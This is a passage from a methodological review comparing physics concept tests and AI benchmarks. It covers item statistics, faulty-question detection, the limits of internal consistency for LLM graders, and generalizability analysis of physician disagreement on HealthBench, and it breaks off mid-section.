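Some questions allow too many good arguments to fit in a list of reasonable length. On question 9, students can reason from work, from the electric field, or by shifting the potential, and Wilcox and Pollock had to leave out many partly correct versions of each. They also doubt that the new test would have matched the old one so well without the earlier written answers. The format saves grading time only after someone has graded and sorted a large set of free responses.

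The coupled, multiple-response format has still proved useful. Madsen and colleagues recommend the new CUE in their *Resource Letter* to instructors who want easy grading and comparable scores. Rainey, Vignal and Wilcox (2022) adopted the format for a test of thermodynamics and statistical mechanics, described in *Validation of a coupled, multiple response assessment for upper-division thermal physics*. It let them collect information about students' reasoning in an online test that instructors could assign outside class.

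### The dipole question at Oregon State

The two formats gave very different results at Oregon State on the question about dipole moments. Zwolak and Manogue report an average of 7.2% for 86 students who took the free-response version and 50% for 21 who took the new one. There are several possible explanations:

- **The task changed.** The free-response question asks whether one arrangement of charges has a dipole moment of zero, and requires an explanation. The new version asks which of four arrangements has a dipole moment of zero, with no explanation.
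- **More students answered.** Only 9.5% gave no answer in the new version, compared with the 42% or so who left the free-response question blank or wrote "I don't know".
- **Recognising an answer is easier than producing one.** Students may be able to pick out a suitable arrangement without being able to explain why it works.

By a rough calculation, if as many students had answered the free-response question as answered the new version, but no more successfully than those who did, the average would have risen only from 7.2% to about 11%. Dropping the required explanation could matter more: with full credit for every bare appeal to symmetry, the average would have been about 24%, or about 38% with the higher response rate as well.

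The remaining 12 points could come from easier recognition, from the choice of arrangements, or from chance, since the 50% has a standard error of 9.4 points. The 38% estimate is probably too high, because students who wrote "I don't know" would likely have done worse than those who tried. Still, most of the sevenfold increase could have come from requiring less of students.

Two other questions are better evidence that recognition is easier, because their tasks changed less. Average scores rose from 52.5% to 69% on a Gauss's law question and from 40.7% to 57.1% on one about the delta function, which describes charge concentrated at a point or on a surface. Neither question became significantly easier at Colorado. A new format can therefore match the old one for the students it was designed around but give different results elsewhere, although 21 students are too few to measure the difference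 well.

Zwolak and Manogue report that the increase on the dipole question at Colorado was only 2 to 3 points. This is hard to reconcile with the 2014 comparison if question 15 there is the dipole question, as the numbering and the missing explanation suggest.

### Marking written answers by computer

The Alternative Mechanics Survey is a version of the Force Concept Inventory in which students answer in their own words and a computer marks the answers. Parker, Hedgeland and colleagues describe it in *Establishing a physics concept inventory using computer marked free response questions*. They collected 8,091 answers from 611 high school and university students over three academic years.

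The marking software only matches text, unlike a language model. Its rules specify which words an answer must contain, in what order and how close together, and which negations make it wrong. The software marks each answer as either right or wrong. To check the rules, five people with a background in physics marked the same answers. The majority verdict counted as correct, except when the markers split three to two, in which case the researchers decided. They then revised the rules wherever the software had disagreed with the human verdict, and tried them on the next group of students.

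| Version | Questions with written answers | Questions with kappa of at least 0.8 | Range of kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 10 | 0.28–0.98 |
| 2 | 25 | 12 | 0.22–1.00 |
| 3 | 25 | 23 | 0.73–1.00 |

Version 2 did poorly partly because seven questions had just changed from multiple choice to written answers. The researchers borrowed marking rules for them from similar questions, and none of the seven reached a kappa of 0.8. Rules that had worked before could also fail with new students. On one question, kappa fell from 0.81 to 0.44 between the first two versions. By version 3, all seven converted questions had passed, so the rules could become accurate once the researchers had seen enough answers to each question.

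The software never marked one question reliably. The question asks what happens to a moving box when the force pushing it stops, and a correct answer must say that the box slows down and then stops. After 432 answers, the rules still couldn't reliably separate complete answers from incomplete ones, so the researchers changed the question back to multiple choice. Almost everyone correctly answered another question, about the forces on a stone in flight. Such a high share of correct answers tends to lower kappa, and the researchers removed the question.

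The final version has 21 written-answer questions and 10 multiple-choice ones, including several about trajectories, which are hard to describe in words. The test as a whole was also internally consistent, with a Kuder-Richardson reliability, which reflects how strongly scores on different questions vary together, of 0.92 for version 1 and 0.87 for version 2. But the researchers collected no new answers for the final version, so the rules for three reworded questions remain untested.

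### Final answers without the reasoning

Ansari and colleagues' audit of six physics benchmarks went further than either of these tests by scoring only the final answer, although one of the benchmarks, PRISM-Physics, can also score the steps. After the researchers corrected faulty questions and grading, GPT-5.6-Sol averaged at least 87% on five of the six benchmarks. These scores would overstate the model's ability if it often reached right answers for wrong reasons, like the students who chose superposition but subtracted charges.

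In physics, this seems to be rare. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solve 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam in numbered steps. Physicists looked for the first false step in most of the solutions, two language models did so separately in all of them, and the lead author settled disagreements. Of the 237 solutions, 154 had the correct final answer:

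| Worst problem in the solution | Solutions |
|---|---|
| No error found | 130 |
| An error in an idea that the model was only exploring or later corrected | 8 |
| A false claim that the answer didn't depend on | 7 |
| A slip in arithmetic or algebra that didn't change the answer | 7 |
| No valid argument for the answer | 2 |

About 16% of the correct answers came with an error, but only about 1% were correct by luck. One of the lucky answers was to a question about whether a resonance frequency goes up or down when a violin is muted. The model correctly answered "down", but its argument was about the amplitude.

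These counts may be somewhat low, because the people and models checking the solutions knew the correct answer, which could have made subtle errors easier to miss, and because plausible but unproven claims didn't count as errors. The researchers had also excluded multiple-choice questions to make lucky guesses less likely. A wrong argument is much more likely to lead to the right method from a list of eight than to the right number, which may be why the problem was more common among the CUE students.

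Mathematicians usually expect a complete proof, and more correct answers fail by that standard. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had experienced competitors judge the proofs behind correct answers to competition problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 had similar scores for final answers alone. Requiring a valid proof lowered Gemini's score by 8% but o3's by almost 30%, to 59.5%.

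Correct answers rest on faulty reasoning more often when problems invite shortcuts. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) used 32 questions that a weaker model had answered correctly only by faulty reasoning. Among correct answers, the reasoning was faulty in 4 of 29 for GPT-5, 8 of 27 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 12 of 25 for o4-mini. These rates are weak evidence about ordinary benchmarks because of how the researchers chose the questions.

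Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, found that scores which count a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds are especially vulnerable to false positives, because each extra attempt gives the model another chance to be right by luck.

Final-answer scoring also gives no credit for good reasoning that ends in a wrong answer. In one question from Ansari and colleagues' audit, GPT-5.6-Sol had to add three symmetry factors, numbers used in quantum field theory calculations. In all four attempts it correctly found 48, 16 and 128, but then added their reciprocals, giving about 0.09 instead of 192. All four attempts got zero on the benchmark, though a physics teacher would probably have given them most of the marks.

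Computer-marked formats also miss differences in how well models explain their answers. For one problem in *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (2025), a set of research-level physics questions, an expert found o3's derivations among the clearest. GPT-5's answers to another problem were consistently correct, but were often written as bullet points with incomplete sentences.

Scoring the reasoning brings back disagreement between graders. *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) tests models on proofs of research-level results in mathematics, and then on smaller follow-up questions that a computer can mark. In the benchmark's 2026 results, GPT-5.4 scored 75% on the follow-up questions and gave complete proofs for an estimated 49% of the main problems. The two figures cover different sets of problems, and the follow-up questions can be much easier than the main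 problems. One problem, for example, requires a formula that holds for every whole number from 2 upwards, while its follow-up questions require only three values. The gap therefore doesn't mean that a quarter of the model's answers were lucky.

IMProofBench uses human grading for ten models and tests many others on the follow-up questions alone. The scores for follow-up answers and proofs had a correlation of 0.51, so the answers are a useful but limited guide to proof quality. When Schmitt and colleagues had several mathematicians grade some of the same proofs from 0 to 3, the scores matched exactly in only 56.2% of cases. Dekoninck and colleagues' judges, who only had to call a proof correct or incorrect, agreed in 90.4% of cases.

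## Item difficulty, discrimination and internal consistency

Developers of any test need to know whether each question belongs in it. Physics education researchers check this with statistics computed from a single table of scores, with a row for each student and a column for each item, so no second person has to grade the answers. AI researchers now use the same statistics to find faulty benchmark questions and, with less justification, to assess models that grade answers.

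### The four statistics

Suppose five students answer four items worth up to 2 points each:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Student B | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Student C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Student D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Student E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Difficulty** | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.30 | |
| **Item-rest correlation** | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.93 | −0.54 | |

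**Item difficulty** is the average score on an item divided by the maximum score, so a higher figure means an easier item. For a right-or-wrong item, it is the share p of students who answer correctly. The variance of such an item is p(1 − p), so an item that nearly everyone gets right or nearly everyone gets wrong hardly separates students. Test developers usually accept difficulties from 0.3 to 0.9.

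An item's average score is less informative when partial credit is allowed. The difficulty is 0.5 if every student gets half marks, and also if half the students get full marks and the rest get nothing, but the item distinguishes between students only in the second case. Baily and colleagues consider the usual difficulty index unsuitable for CURrENT and report the average score on each question instead.

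**Item-rest correlation** measures discrimination, or how well an item separates stronger students from weaker ones. It is the Pearson correlation between the score on item i, X_i, and the total on all the other items, T − X_i:

r = cov(X_i, T − X_i) / (SD(X_i) × SD(T − X_i))

When researchers correlate an item's scores with total scores, they leave the item out of the total because it would otherwise correlate partly with itself. The same formula works with partial credit. The usual minimum acceptable correlation is 0.2. Item 4 in the example has a correlation of −0.54, which means that students who did well on the other items tended to do worse on this one. A wrong answer key could cause this.

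**Ferguson's delta** measures how widely the totals are spread over the possible scores:

δ = (N² − Σf²) / (N² − N²/(K + 1))

N is the number of students, f is the number who got each total, and K is the highest possible total. Delta is 0 if everyone gets the same total and 1 if the students are spread evenly over all the possible totals. In the example, two students have the same total and the other three each have a different total, so Σf² is 7 and delta is (25 − 7)/(25 − 25/9), or 0.81. Values above 0.9 count as good.

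In the original formula, K is the number of right-or-wrong items, and there is no standard way to adapt the formula to partial credit. Baily and colleagues calculated the statistic once with the number of points on the test as K and once with every scoring element converted to right or wrong, and got 0.99 both times.

**Cronbach's alpha** measures internal consistency, or how strongly the items vary together. For k items,

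α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − Σvar(X_i)/var(T))

If the items are unrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances, and alpha is 0. If students who do well on one item tend to do well on the others, the total varies more and alpha rises. The same formula works for items with partial credit. For right-or-wrong items, each variance is p(1 − p), and researchers call the result KR-20. In the example, alpha is 0.65 with all four items and 0.95 without item 4.

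Alpha is a conservative estimate of a test's reliability if the errors on different items are independent. A grader who is too generous to a student on every item violates that assumption and can raise alpha.

### Results for CURrENT and the CUE

Baily and colleagues collected CURrENT results from 500 students at nine institutions. Wilcox and Pollock calculated the free-response figures below for the CUE when they compared the two formats at Colorado, and later calculated the multiple-response figures from a sample of 421 students.

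| | CURrENT | CUE, free response | CUE, multiple response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 500 | 49 | 421 |
| Item-rest correlations | 0.32 to 0.47 | within 0.24 to 0.71 | 0.28 to 0.55 |
| Ferguson's delta | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Cronbach's alpha | 0.74 or 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.82 |

Chasteen and Pollock had earlier found an alpha of 0.82 for the free-response CUE.

CURrENT's alpha was 0.74 with the 15 sub-questions as items and 0.70 with the six whole questions as items. Parts of the same question share a physical situation, so a student who misreads it may lose marks on several parts. Treating the parts as separate items counts those linked losses as internal consistency, so 0.70 is the safer estimate.

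Alpha also rises with the number of items. If all items have equal variances and an average correlation of ρ with one another,

α = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

By this formula, an alpha of 0.74 for 15 sub-questions implies an average correlation between them of only about 0.16. A test with 30 sub-questions of the same quality would have an alpha of 0.85 because it is longer.

Baily and colleagues treat alpha values from 0.7 to 0.9 as adequate, while Wilcox and Pollock cite a minimum of 0.8 for low-stakes testing of individuals. CURrENT's alpha of 0.74 is below that minimum, so the test is better suited to comparing courses than to judging single students. The typical error in one student's score is the standard deviation of the scores times √(1 − α). The reported uncertainty in the average suggests a standard deviation of about 20 points out of 100, so the error is 20 × √0.26, or about 10 points.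 The two CURrENT graders' totals differed by only 3 points on average, so a student's score seems to depend much more on which questions are in the test than on who grades it. The 10-point estimate may be too high, because a test that measures several abilities tends to have a lower alpha, and neither group assumes that its test measures just one.

Delta is a much less demanding statistic. If totals on CURrENT's 60-point scale were normally distributed with a standard deviation of just 3 points, delta would still be about 0.92. Delta also depends on sample size, since a small class leaves many possible totals unused. For the multiple-response CUE, delta was 0.97 with 45 students and 0.99 with 421. *Multiple-choice Assessment for Upper-division Electricity and Magnetism* (2013) reports 0.95 for both the free-response CUE and an early multiple-choice version. Readers can infer little about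 the tests from differences this small.

### Finding weak items

In the comparison at Colorado, question 15 of the multiple-response CUE had an item-rest correlation of 0.17, the only one below 0.2 on either version. The change of format had removed the question's written explanation. When Wilcox and Pollock gave credit only for perfect answers, the correlation rose to 0.24, which suggested that the scoring might have caused the low figure. Chance could also explain it, because with 45 students the margin of error on such a correlation is almost 0.3. In the later sample of 421 students, every item had a correlation of at least 0.28. A low correlation in one or two classes is therefore weak grounds for deleting a question, though it does justify re-examining it.

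A low average score does not mean a question is faulty. Students averaged less than 50% on 11 of the CUE's 17 questions. On CURrENT's question about the divergence of the current density in a narrowing wire, 51% of 284 students answered incorrectly. Many thought the divergence could not be zero because the current density increases as the wire narrows. Baily and colleagues report that this finding led to changes in teaching that improved students' understanding.

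### Why small classes rule out item response theory

Classical statistics mix the properties of the items with those of the students who happened to take the test. Item response theory (IRT) tries to separate them. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the probability of a correct answer depends only on the difference between the student's ability θ and the item's difficulty b:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

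A weak class and a strong class would get different average scores on an item, but if the model fits, both sets of results should give the same estimate of the item's difficulty, b, apart from chance and the choice of zero point. More complex versions of the model also estimate how sharply each item discriminates and how often students guess.

According to Wilcox and Pollock, these estimates require more than 100 students even with the simplest right-or-wrong model, and partial credit raises the number. For example, an item that can score 0, 2 or 5 needs one difficulty estimate for reaching 2 points and another for reaching 5. Baily and colleagues say the estimates need many hundreds of students. Their classes at Colorado have 30 to 60 students, and the 500 students in their sample came from 16 courses.

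Developers also need the estimates while they are still revising the test, and each substantial revision would require new data, possibly from several universities and semesters. Both groups therefore used only classical statistics.

### Why the figures depend on the population

Classical test statistics have the drawback that they depend on the students tested as well as the test. The item-rest correlations for CURrENT's six questions ranged from 0.40 to 0.49 in the earlier report by Ryan and colleagues, compared with 0.32 to 0.47 in the sample of 500. Students in different courses also struggled with different questions. Those in three courses did poorly on question 2, and those in two courses did particularly poorly on questions 4 and 5.

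Reliability, as the earlier example of two classes showed, drops when true scores lie close together. With an error SD of 5 points, it would be:

| SD of true scores | Reliability |
|---|---|
| 15 | 225/(225 + 25) = 0.90 |
| 3 | 9/(9 + 25) = 0.26 |

Psychometricians call this drop range restriction.

A leaderboard that includes old, small AI models alongside the latest ones may resemble the first row, and the few systems at the top may resemble the second. If two of those top systems have true scores 3 points apart, independent errors with an SD of 5 points will put them in the wrong order about a third of the time. For two systems 15 points apart, this would happen about 2% of the time. To rank the top systems with a reliability of 0.90, the error SD would have to fall from 5 points to 1, which would take 25 times as many questions if errors on different questions are independent.

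### Systems or answers as examinees

For students, it is obvious who the examinees are. AI researchers can treat either whole systems or single answers as examinees, and the same statistics then have different meanings:

| | Systems as examinees | Answers as examinees |
|---|---|---|
| Rows of the table | AI systems | Single answers |
| Columns of the table | Benchmark questions | Rubric criteria |
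| Item difficulty | How well these systems do on a question | How often these answers meet a criterion |
| Item-rest correlation | Whether systems that do well elsewhere do well on this question | Whether answers that meet the other criteria meet this one |
| Alpha or KR-20 | How consistently the questions rank the systems | How consistently the criteria rank the answers |

Neither design provides a separate estimate of the grader's errors if the same grader scores everything.

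### Finding faulty questions in AI benchmarks

Treating AI systems as examinees helps find bad questions. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) introduces OpenEval, a collection of AI systems' results on individual questions. It includes results for 66 models on 567 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and for 72 newer models on 1,000 questions from its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. One MMLU question had an item-rest correlation of 0.84. On others, with correlations near or below zero, some models that did well on the rest of the test did worse than weaker models. MMLU-Pro had a smaller share of weak items, but some remained despite expert review, and many of its questions were too easy for the newer models. In a larger pool of 122 models, the figures for MMLU-Pro changed little when the researchers left out one developer's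 models at a time.

OpenEval also shows that questions can vary together for reasons other than the skill they are meant to test. In one task from bAbI, a test of basic reasoning, models had to work out which animal a particular animal was afraid of. The 1,000 questions fell into three groups, and a model tended to get the questions within a group right or wrong together. The correct answer was almost always "wolf" in one group, "sheep" in another, and "mouse" or "cat" in the third. The models' scores seem to have depended partly on which animals they tended to name, not only on how well they could reason.

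Weak correlations often point to real faults. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) ranked the questions in nine benchmarks by their average correlation with the other questions, using results from 40 to 91 models per benchmark. Experts then examined the 50 most suspicious questions in each benchmark and found clear flaws in up to 84% of them.

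Some of the flaws were in the grading. One question from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, asks how many dollars Peter paid for popsicles and ice cream. The grading program accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". In a question from the safety benchmark AIR-Bench, "bird" is slang for a woman. Models that missed this and wrote about birds scored better than models that understood the request, a reversal that lowers the item's correlation with the rest of the test.

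*Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue, 2026) compares statistics on questions that earlier reviews had classified as good or bad. For each statistic, it calculates the probability that a randomly chosen bad question would look more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, where guessing would give 0.5.

| Statistic | High-school mathematics | GSM8K | Five MMLU subjects |
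|---|---|---|---|
| Item-rest correlation | 0.789 | 0.870 | 0.871 |
| Change in alpha without the item | 0.805 | 0.873 | 0.850 |
| Signed isotonic R² | 0.908 | 0.873 | 0.861 |

The last statistic, which the paper introduces, measures how well a curve that never slopes downwards can predict scores on one question from scores on another. The result is negative if the two sets of scores tend to move in opposite directions. This statistic was clearly better than the two older ones only on high-school mathematics. It also accepts partial credit and still ranked among the best methods in samples of 50 respondents, so it could suit rubric-scored benchmarks. Like the others, it can't identify why a question looks suspicious. The cause may be a wrong answer key, ambiguous wording, or a legitimate skill that the rest of the test doesn't measure.

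The choice of models can also heavily affect which questions look suspicious. In *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026) ranked six models by overall performance and had each answer every question 20 times. They flagged a question if its results departed from that ranking by more than chance would explain. On GSM8K, they flagged 3.8% of questions with models from the Qwen2.5 family, but 28.1% with a mix of Llama, GLM and DeepSeek models. Different families may have different strengths, so a question can reverse the order of two models without being faulty. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the share flagged was between 48% and 58% for all three sets of models tested.

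Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. They tested only right-or-wrong scoring and left free-response formats to future work. Rubric-scored tests often use far fewer models. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reports item-rest correlations from −0.02 to 0.95 for 30 rubric-scored scenarios, based on only seven models. It rates the 23 scenarios with correlations of 0.4 or more as "excellent". With seven models, however, a correlation must reach about 0.75 to be statistically distinguishable from zero.

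### Internal consistency and the grader

A single system can produce thousands of answers, so treating answers as examinees solves the shortage of data, but it is still hard to tell why the criteria vary together. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) pooled 210 attempts by AI agents and found that scores on its five rubric criteria were strongly correlated. It suggests that the rubric measures two or three underlying qualities rather than five. Good reports may be good in several ways at once, but a grader who applies one general impression to every criterion would produce the same pattern. GPT-4-32k seemed to grade the thermodynamics exam this way.

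Two extreme cases show how little KR-20 has to do with accuracy:

- **A careless grader** flips a coin for each answer, then marks all ten criteria as met or all ten as not met. The criteria agree perfectly, so KR-20 is 1.
- **A perfect grader** scores answers that each contain a random selection of ten possible elements. Each element has a 50% chance of appearing, whatever else the answer contains. KR-20 is about 0.

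In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) used a real model grader to demonstrate the problem. Zhu constructed 210 short answers to 15 science questions and gave each question a checklist of ten elements. Each answer contained a random selection of these elements, so the correct verdicts were known in advance. Zhu often replaced a missing element with a statement that was false or merely related. In an answer about refrigerators, for example, the false statement was that evaporation "releases heat into the interior".

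Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic released in 2025, then decided which elements each answer contained. It returned usable verdicts for 180 answers, and 4.72% of those verdicts were wrong. For example, it credited the refrigerator answer with including an expansion valve, which the answer never mentioned. KR-20 was 0.5223 on Haiku's verdicts and 0.5231 on the error-free verdicts for the same answers, so the 0.52 does not measure how reliably Haiku graded.

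The match was partly a coincidence. If Haiku had made independent errors at the same rates, KR-20 would have averaged 0.47. But its errors tended to occur together in the same answers, which made the verdicts more consistent and raised KR-20 again. The 180 answers also covered only 13 questions, so the margin of error on the difference between the two coefficients is about 0.07.

Zhu then simulated answers whose quality varied by different amounts. With a spread of 0, every answer had a 50% chance of containing each element. With a spread of 0.8, the chance varied from 10% for the worst answers to 90% for the best. The simulated grader's errors were independent, and KR-20 came out as follows:

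| Spread of answer quality | 4.72% of verdicts wrong | 10% wrong | 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.46 |

At Haiku's error rate, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on the answers. This is range restriction again. A little algebra explains the rest of the table. If s is the spread and e is the error rate, the average correlation between criteria in this simulation should be

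ρ = (s²/3) × (1 − 2e)²

and KR-20 should be about 10ρ/(1 + 9ρ). The spread and the error rate affect KR-20 only through the combination s × (1 − 2e), so KR-20 alone can't reveal either one. A spread of 0.6 with 10% errors and a spread of 0.8 with 20% errors both give a ρ of 0.077. Zhu's simulated values for these cases were 0.451 and 0.457, even though one grader made twice as many errors as the other.

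Two other statistics that need no correct verdicts had the same problem. The dependability index, from generalizability theory, reflects how far the answers are from the pass mark compared with the measurement error. Livingston–Lewis accuracy estimates how often a pass or fail would match the result on a much larger set of similar criteria. With a pass mark of five elements out of ten, Zhu found:

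| | Haiku's verdicts | Error-free verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Dependability index | 0.600 | 0.543 |
| Livingston–Lewis accuracy | 0.812 | 0.781 |
| Actual share of correct pass-or-fail decisions | 0.928 | 1 |

Haiku did better than a perfect grader on the first two.

Internal consistency can therefore show whether a set of criteria ranks one set of answers consistently when one grader scores them. It can't show how accurate the grader is. Comparing several graders on the same answers removes the effect of differences between sets of answers, but the grader with the highest alpha may still be the one that repeats its mistakes most consistently. Zhu criticises a paper by Choi and colleagues, who concluded that any model with a reliability under 0.7 was basically unfit to grade. Their figure came from a different statistical model, but it also depends on how much the answers vary in quality.

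Zhu's experiment has limits, though they don't affect the algebra. The answers repeated checklist elements word for word, which probably made grading easier than it would be in practice, and Haiku was the only model tested. If the 30 answers without usable verdicts count as wrong decisions, the share of correct pass-or-fail decisions falls from 92.8% to 79.5%.

A developer can learn more about a grader by comparing even a sample of its verdicts with correct ones than from any of these coefficients. In Zhu's data, Haiku accepted 10.4% of the elements that were missing but rejected only 0.1% of those that were present, so its scores were too high. Five of the 130 checklist elements accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, and a developer could start by rewriting those five.

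## How much disagreement comes from graders, criteria and answers

Haiku was the only grader, so internal consistency could not separate its mistakes from real differences between the answers. With several graders and items, researchers can estimate how much each source contributes to the variation in scores. The standard method is generalizability theory, which splits the single error term of classical test theory into a separate variance for each condition of the measurement.

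### Generalizability theory

The method has four steps:

1. Name the thing being measured, such as a student, an AI system or a single answer.
2. List the conditions that could have been different, such as the grader, the item or criterion, the wording of a model grader's instructions, and the occasion. Each of these is called a facet.
3. Estimate a variance for each facet and each combination of facets, ideally from pilot data in which every grader scores every item.
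4. Use the variances to predict the reliability of other designs.

The second step is a choice because, as Lee and Harris (2025) stress in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, no list of conditions is correct for every purpose. If the same two people will always grade a test, how others would have graded it is irrelevant, but differences between graders are part of the error when anyone might grade it.

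Brennan's *Generalizability Theory* (1992) illustrates the method with invented figures for a writing test. Every student writes on several topics, and every grader reads all the essays.

| Source | Variance |
|---|---|
| Students differ in ability | 0.25 |
| Some topics are harder | 0.06 |
| Some graders are stricter | 0.02 |
| Students do better on some topics than on others | 0.15 |
| Graders rank the students differently | 0.04 |
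| Some graders are stricter on certain topics | 0.00 |
| Leftover | 0.12 |

Only the first variance is what the test is meant to measure. Averaging over more items (here, topics) or more graders shrinks the others. With n_i items and n_g graders who each score all of them, the error variances are

relative error = var(student × item)/n_i + var(student × grader)/n_g + var(leftover)/(n_i × n_g)

absolute error = relative error + var(item)/n_i + var(grader)/n_g + var(item × grader)/(n_i × n_g)

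Relative error affects how students rank. Absolute error also includes anything that moves everyone's score together, such as a strict grader, so it matters when students have to reach a pass mark. Each type of error has its own reliability coefficient:

generalizability coefficient = var(student) / (var(student) + relative error)

dependability index = var(student) / (var(student) + absolute error)

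Suppose the school can afford four readings per student. If four graders read one essay, the relative error is 0.15 + 0.04/4 + 0.12/4, or 0.19, and the generalizability coefficient is 0.25/0.44, or 0.57. The same calculation for other designs gives:

| Design | Readings per student | Generalizability | Dependability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One topic, one grader | 1 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| One topic, four graders | 4 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
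| Two topics, two graders | 4 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Four topics, one grader | 4 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Four topics, a different grader for each | 4 | 0.76 | 0.72 |

Adding topics helps much more than adding graders. With one topic, even unlimited graders could raise generalizability only to 0.25/(0.25 + 0.15), or 0.63, because a student who happened to get a good topic would still have an advantage. The last design takes no more reading than the one above it, but a grader who overrates a student affects one score instead of four.

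These variances are invented, and a test with a vague rubric could show the opposite pattern. CURrENT seems to resemble Brennan's example, with more error from the choice of questions than from the grader.

For a model grader, the facets can be the model, the wording of its instructions, and the run. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) uses simulated scores for 120 requests written by learners of English, with three models grading each request five times under each of four versions of the instructions. Repeated runs of the same model with the same instructions agree closely, with a median Krippendorff's alpha of 0.93. But the generalizability coefficient of a single run is only 0.74, because another model or wording would have ranked the requests differently. Four more runs with the same model and wording raise it to 0.78, while four runs spread over two models and two wordings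 give 0.88.

Kishore chose the variances, so the figures are not evidence of how real models behave, but they show how a repeat test can leave out the main sources of error. In the simulation, all three models also share a bias towards long answers. A shared bias like this makes scores look more reliable because the analysis counts it as a real difference between answers.

### Physicians' verdicts on HealthBench

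In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) applied a simpler version of this analysis to HealthBench, the benchmark of health conversations with yes-or-no criteria. In their data, 186 physicians gave 60,896 verdicts on 29,511 cases, each pairing one AI answer with one criterion. Each of the 34 criteria was used for many answers. The physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time and disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

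Borgohain and Mariathas attribute 2.4% of the variance in verdicts to the physician, 15.8% to the criterion and the remaining 81.8% to neither. The first figure means some physicians were consistently more lenient than others, but not by much. The second means physicians marked some criteria as met much more often than other criteria.

They interpret the 81.8% residual as inconsistency in how physicians judged particular cases. But their model has no term for the case itself, so the residual also includes real differences between answers. If one answer clearly meets a criterion and another clearly fails it, the two verdicts differ even if the physicians agree about both.

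The disagreement rate allows a rough split. If "met" counts as 1 and "not met" as 0, the average squared difference between two physicians' verdicts on a case equals the disagreement rate, 0.225. This is twice the variance within a case, which is therefore about 0.113, or 62% of the total variance of 0.181. Subtracting the physicians' leniency leaves about 60%:

| Source of variance in verdicts | Share |
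|---|---|
| Criterion | 16% |
| Physician's general leniency | 2% |
| Differences between answers judged on the same criterion | about 22% |
| Other disagreement about the same answer | about 60% |

This estimate treats every case as having two graders, which is true of 94.1% of them. Disagreement accounts for roughly three-quarters of the residual, so it is still the largest source. The corresponding kappa is about 0.36, far below the range of 0.70 to 1 for CURrENT's sub-questions.

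The split also resolves an apparent conflict with other research. Borgohain and Mariathas contrast their 2.4% with an ICC of 0.43 between clinicians in a different study, but the 2.4% reflects differences in leniency, while the ICC reflects agreement. A comparable figure for HealthBench is the 38% of variance that comes from criteria and answers, which is close to 0.43.

### Borderline answers and missing context

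Physicians disagreed most about answers of middling quality. If each physician marks a criterion as met with probability p, two of them will disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 50% when p is 0.5 but less than 10% when p is 0.95. Six in ten graders would give the long-wire answer full marks, so 48% of pairs would disagree about it.

In the HealthBench data, the disagreement rate was 38.5% where the average pass rate was below half, and 1.9% where it was above 94%. Some of this difference is arithmetic, because the same verdicts determine both rates. A weaker relationship remained when Borgohain and Mariathas estimated quality without the case in question.

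Labels from a separate group of physicians made it possible to compare two kinds of uncertainty in the conversations. One arose because the user had left out information or phrased the question ambiguously, and the other only because medicine has no settled answer.

| Type of conversation | Cases | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
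| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Physicians who don't know which treatment is best can still agree that an answer should admit the uncertainty, which may explain the second row. When information is missing, they may each imagine a different patient. One might assume that a user with a headache is young and healthy, while another worries about a stroke.

Borgohain and Mariathas emphasise that these categories explain only about 3% of the variance in disagreement, and conclude that most of it would remain even with better-designed conversations. The small percentage is misleading because whether two physicians disagree on a particular case depends largely on chance, even when the underlying rate is known. If the cases with missing context had the same disagreement rate as the rest, the table would show almost a third fewer disagreements.

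That is an optimistic estimate of what better conversations could achieve. The three groups may have had different criteria, some harder to apply, and the analysis doesn't appear to adjust for this. Test writers may also leave out context deliberately, when a good answer should include questions about it. The rubric should then specify those questions.

A statistical model that used other features, such as the length of the answer and the wording of the criterion, predicted disputes only slightly better than guessing (it scored 0.58, where guessing scores 0.5). Developers therefore can't easily save money by sending a second physician only the answers likely to be disputed.

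### Why repeat gradings matter

The remaining disagreement could have two very different causes, which an invented example can illustrate. Suppose 45% of cases are contentious and physicians agree on all the others:

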